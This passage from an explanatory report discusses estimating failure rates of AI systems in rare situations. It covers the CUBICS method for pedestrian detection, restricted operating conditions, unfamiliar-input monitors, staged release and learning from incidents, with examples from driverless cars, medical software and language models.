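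If a detector has found *r* people and missed *s* in one situation, the estimated detection rate and the uncertainty are:

rate = (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula counts one success and one failure before the detector has any results, so a handful of results can't produce an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%. Developers can change this starting assumption. If the situation is uncertain, CUBICS divides the evidence between the possible situations. For example, if rain is 80% likely, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

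Herd and colleagues tried the method on a detector's results for a public collection of driving photographs.

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

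The combined detection rate of 65% hides the poor result in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues treat this mainly as a situation that needs more data, but the data already suggest a real weakness. If the 22 results are independent, a 95% range for the detection rate in these conditions is about 10% to 44%, well below 65%. They may not be independent, since several of the people could have been in the same photograph.

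With even less data, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. The collection contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS gives an estimated detection rate of 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. The high uncertainty means there is almost no evidence behind the estimate, so an engineer should not take it as a prediction that the detector will find one truck in three.

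Herd and colleagues also simulated 5,000 observations across eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates moved towards the correct values. But neither experiment involved a vehicle in operation, and in both the researchers already knew the right answers. A car on the road usually can't detect that it has missed a pedestrian. To find these failures, a company would need another sensor, the human driver's reactions or people who label recordings afterwards, all of which cost money and can be wrong. If all of them missed the pedestrian too, the failure would not be counted.

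The number of situations grows quickly as developers add conditions, and most will have little or no data. CUBICS also gives old results the same weight as new ones, so it may react slowly if performance changes. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall estimate is "blind to scenarios that have never been encountered or conceived". If a traffic officer appears at a clear, sunlit junction, CUBICS will group the result with thousands of ordinary observations of clear daytime driving, which will obscure it.

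### Narrower operating conditions

A developer that can't test every scenario can keep the system away from some of them. Given the results above, a company might keep its cars off the road in fog at dawn and dusk. Waymo restricted freeway driving after its construction-zone incidents.

Broad restrictions can exclude scenarios that nobody has imagined. A truck confined to a fenced quarry, for example, will avoid most of the surprises of a city street. Low speed also helps when something unforeseen happens, because a slow vehicle can stop sooner and does less damage if it hits something. A restriction aimed at a known problem, such as fog, does little about unknown ones.

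These restrictions make the taxi service less useful, since passengers may need it most on the days when it can't run. Conditions can also change during a journey. If fog rolls in while the car is on a bridge, the car needs a safe way to finish the trip or stop. Restricting where a system operates is less effective for a chatbot, because anyone can type an unexpected request into it from anywhere.

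### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers can add a monitor that checks for inputs unlike those in the training data, then slows the car, requests help from a person or withholds an answer. The monitor can do this without identifying an unfamiliar object, as long as it detects that the object is unfamiliar. Young and colleagues' skin cancer classifier failed to detect this when they showed it diseases absent from its training data.

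False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm for 1% of familiar scenes. In a million scenes, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real, so people may learn to ignore them. If the car stops at every alarm, the stops can endanger other traffic.

A monitor may also react too late. At 100 km/h, a car travels nearly 140 metres in five seconds, so a remote operator who needs that long to understand the scene can't prevent an imminent collision. And some dangerous scenes look ordinary, such as a clear junction where a van hides the traffic officer.

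For language models, Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring how close a model comes to producing a harmful answer. Developers could use the highest elicitation probability among recent queries as a warning before the first failure, and to forecast how much longer the model can run at low risk. This monitoring requires extra computation, and someone has to specify the harmful behaviour in advance.

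### Staged release

In a staged release, a company starts with a few cars or users and expands if nothing goes wrong. This exposes the system to real situations that no tester selected, while limiting the number of people it can harm. It also delays the benefits for everyone else and places the early risk on a small group who may not have agreed to it, such as road users who share a junction with a driverless taxi.

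A first stage without serious failures doesn't rule out frequent failures at a larger scale. Suppose a taxi service runs 1,000 journeys a day for 30 days without a serious failure. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one failure in 10,000 journeys. If the company then expands to 100,000 journeys a day, up to ten serious failures a day would still be consistent with its record. It could expand more gradually, but each stage has to last long enough to provide useful evidence.

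A small release won't reveal failures that appear only at full scale, such as many of Waymo's cars stopping during a power cut. It may also end before the first flood or snowstorm.

A staged rollout works best when the company can reverse it. The company can withdraw an online model or take its taxis off the road, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

### Feedback from incidents

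Incidents can reveal scenarios that no tester imagined, which engineers can then add to the test suite. But someone has to suffer or narrowly escape the failure first. The company also has to notice it, record enough detail to understand it, and repair every copy of the system without causing new problems.

The number of failures to expect before a repair is roughly the number of systems in use, multiplied by how often each one fails and how long the repair takes. If 1,000 cars each fail once in 2,000 days on average, and the company needs 14 days to identify and fix the cause, it should expect about seven failures in that time. Seven failures may be acceptable if they only scrape bumpers, but not if they kill people.

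The calculation assumes that failures happen separately. A faulty update can affect a whole fleet within minutes, and a severe storm can disable many parts of a power grid on the same day, before anyone can learn from the first report. Other failures happen gradually but stay hidden. If medical software misses early cancers, doctors may take years to notice the pattern, and by then the software may have examined many thousands of patients.

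Feedback is least useful when even one failure is intolerable. Jones and colleagues make this point about high-stakes misuse of language models, where one harmful answer could lead to a catastrophe. A developer can't wait for such a failure to appear during a staged release and then fix it. The developer has to put protections in place beforehand, for example by denying the model access to dangerous equipment or by not releasing it.
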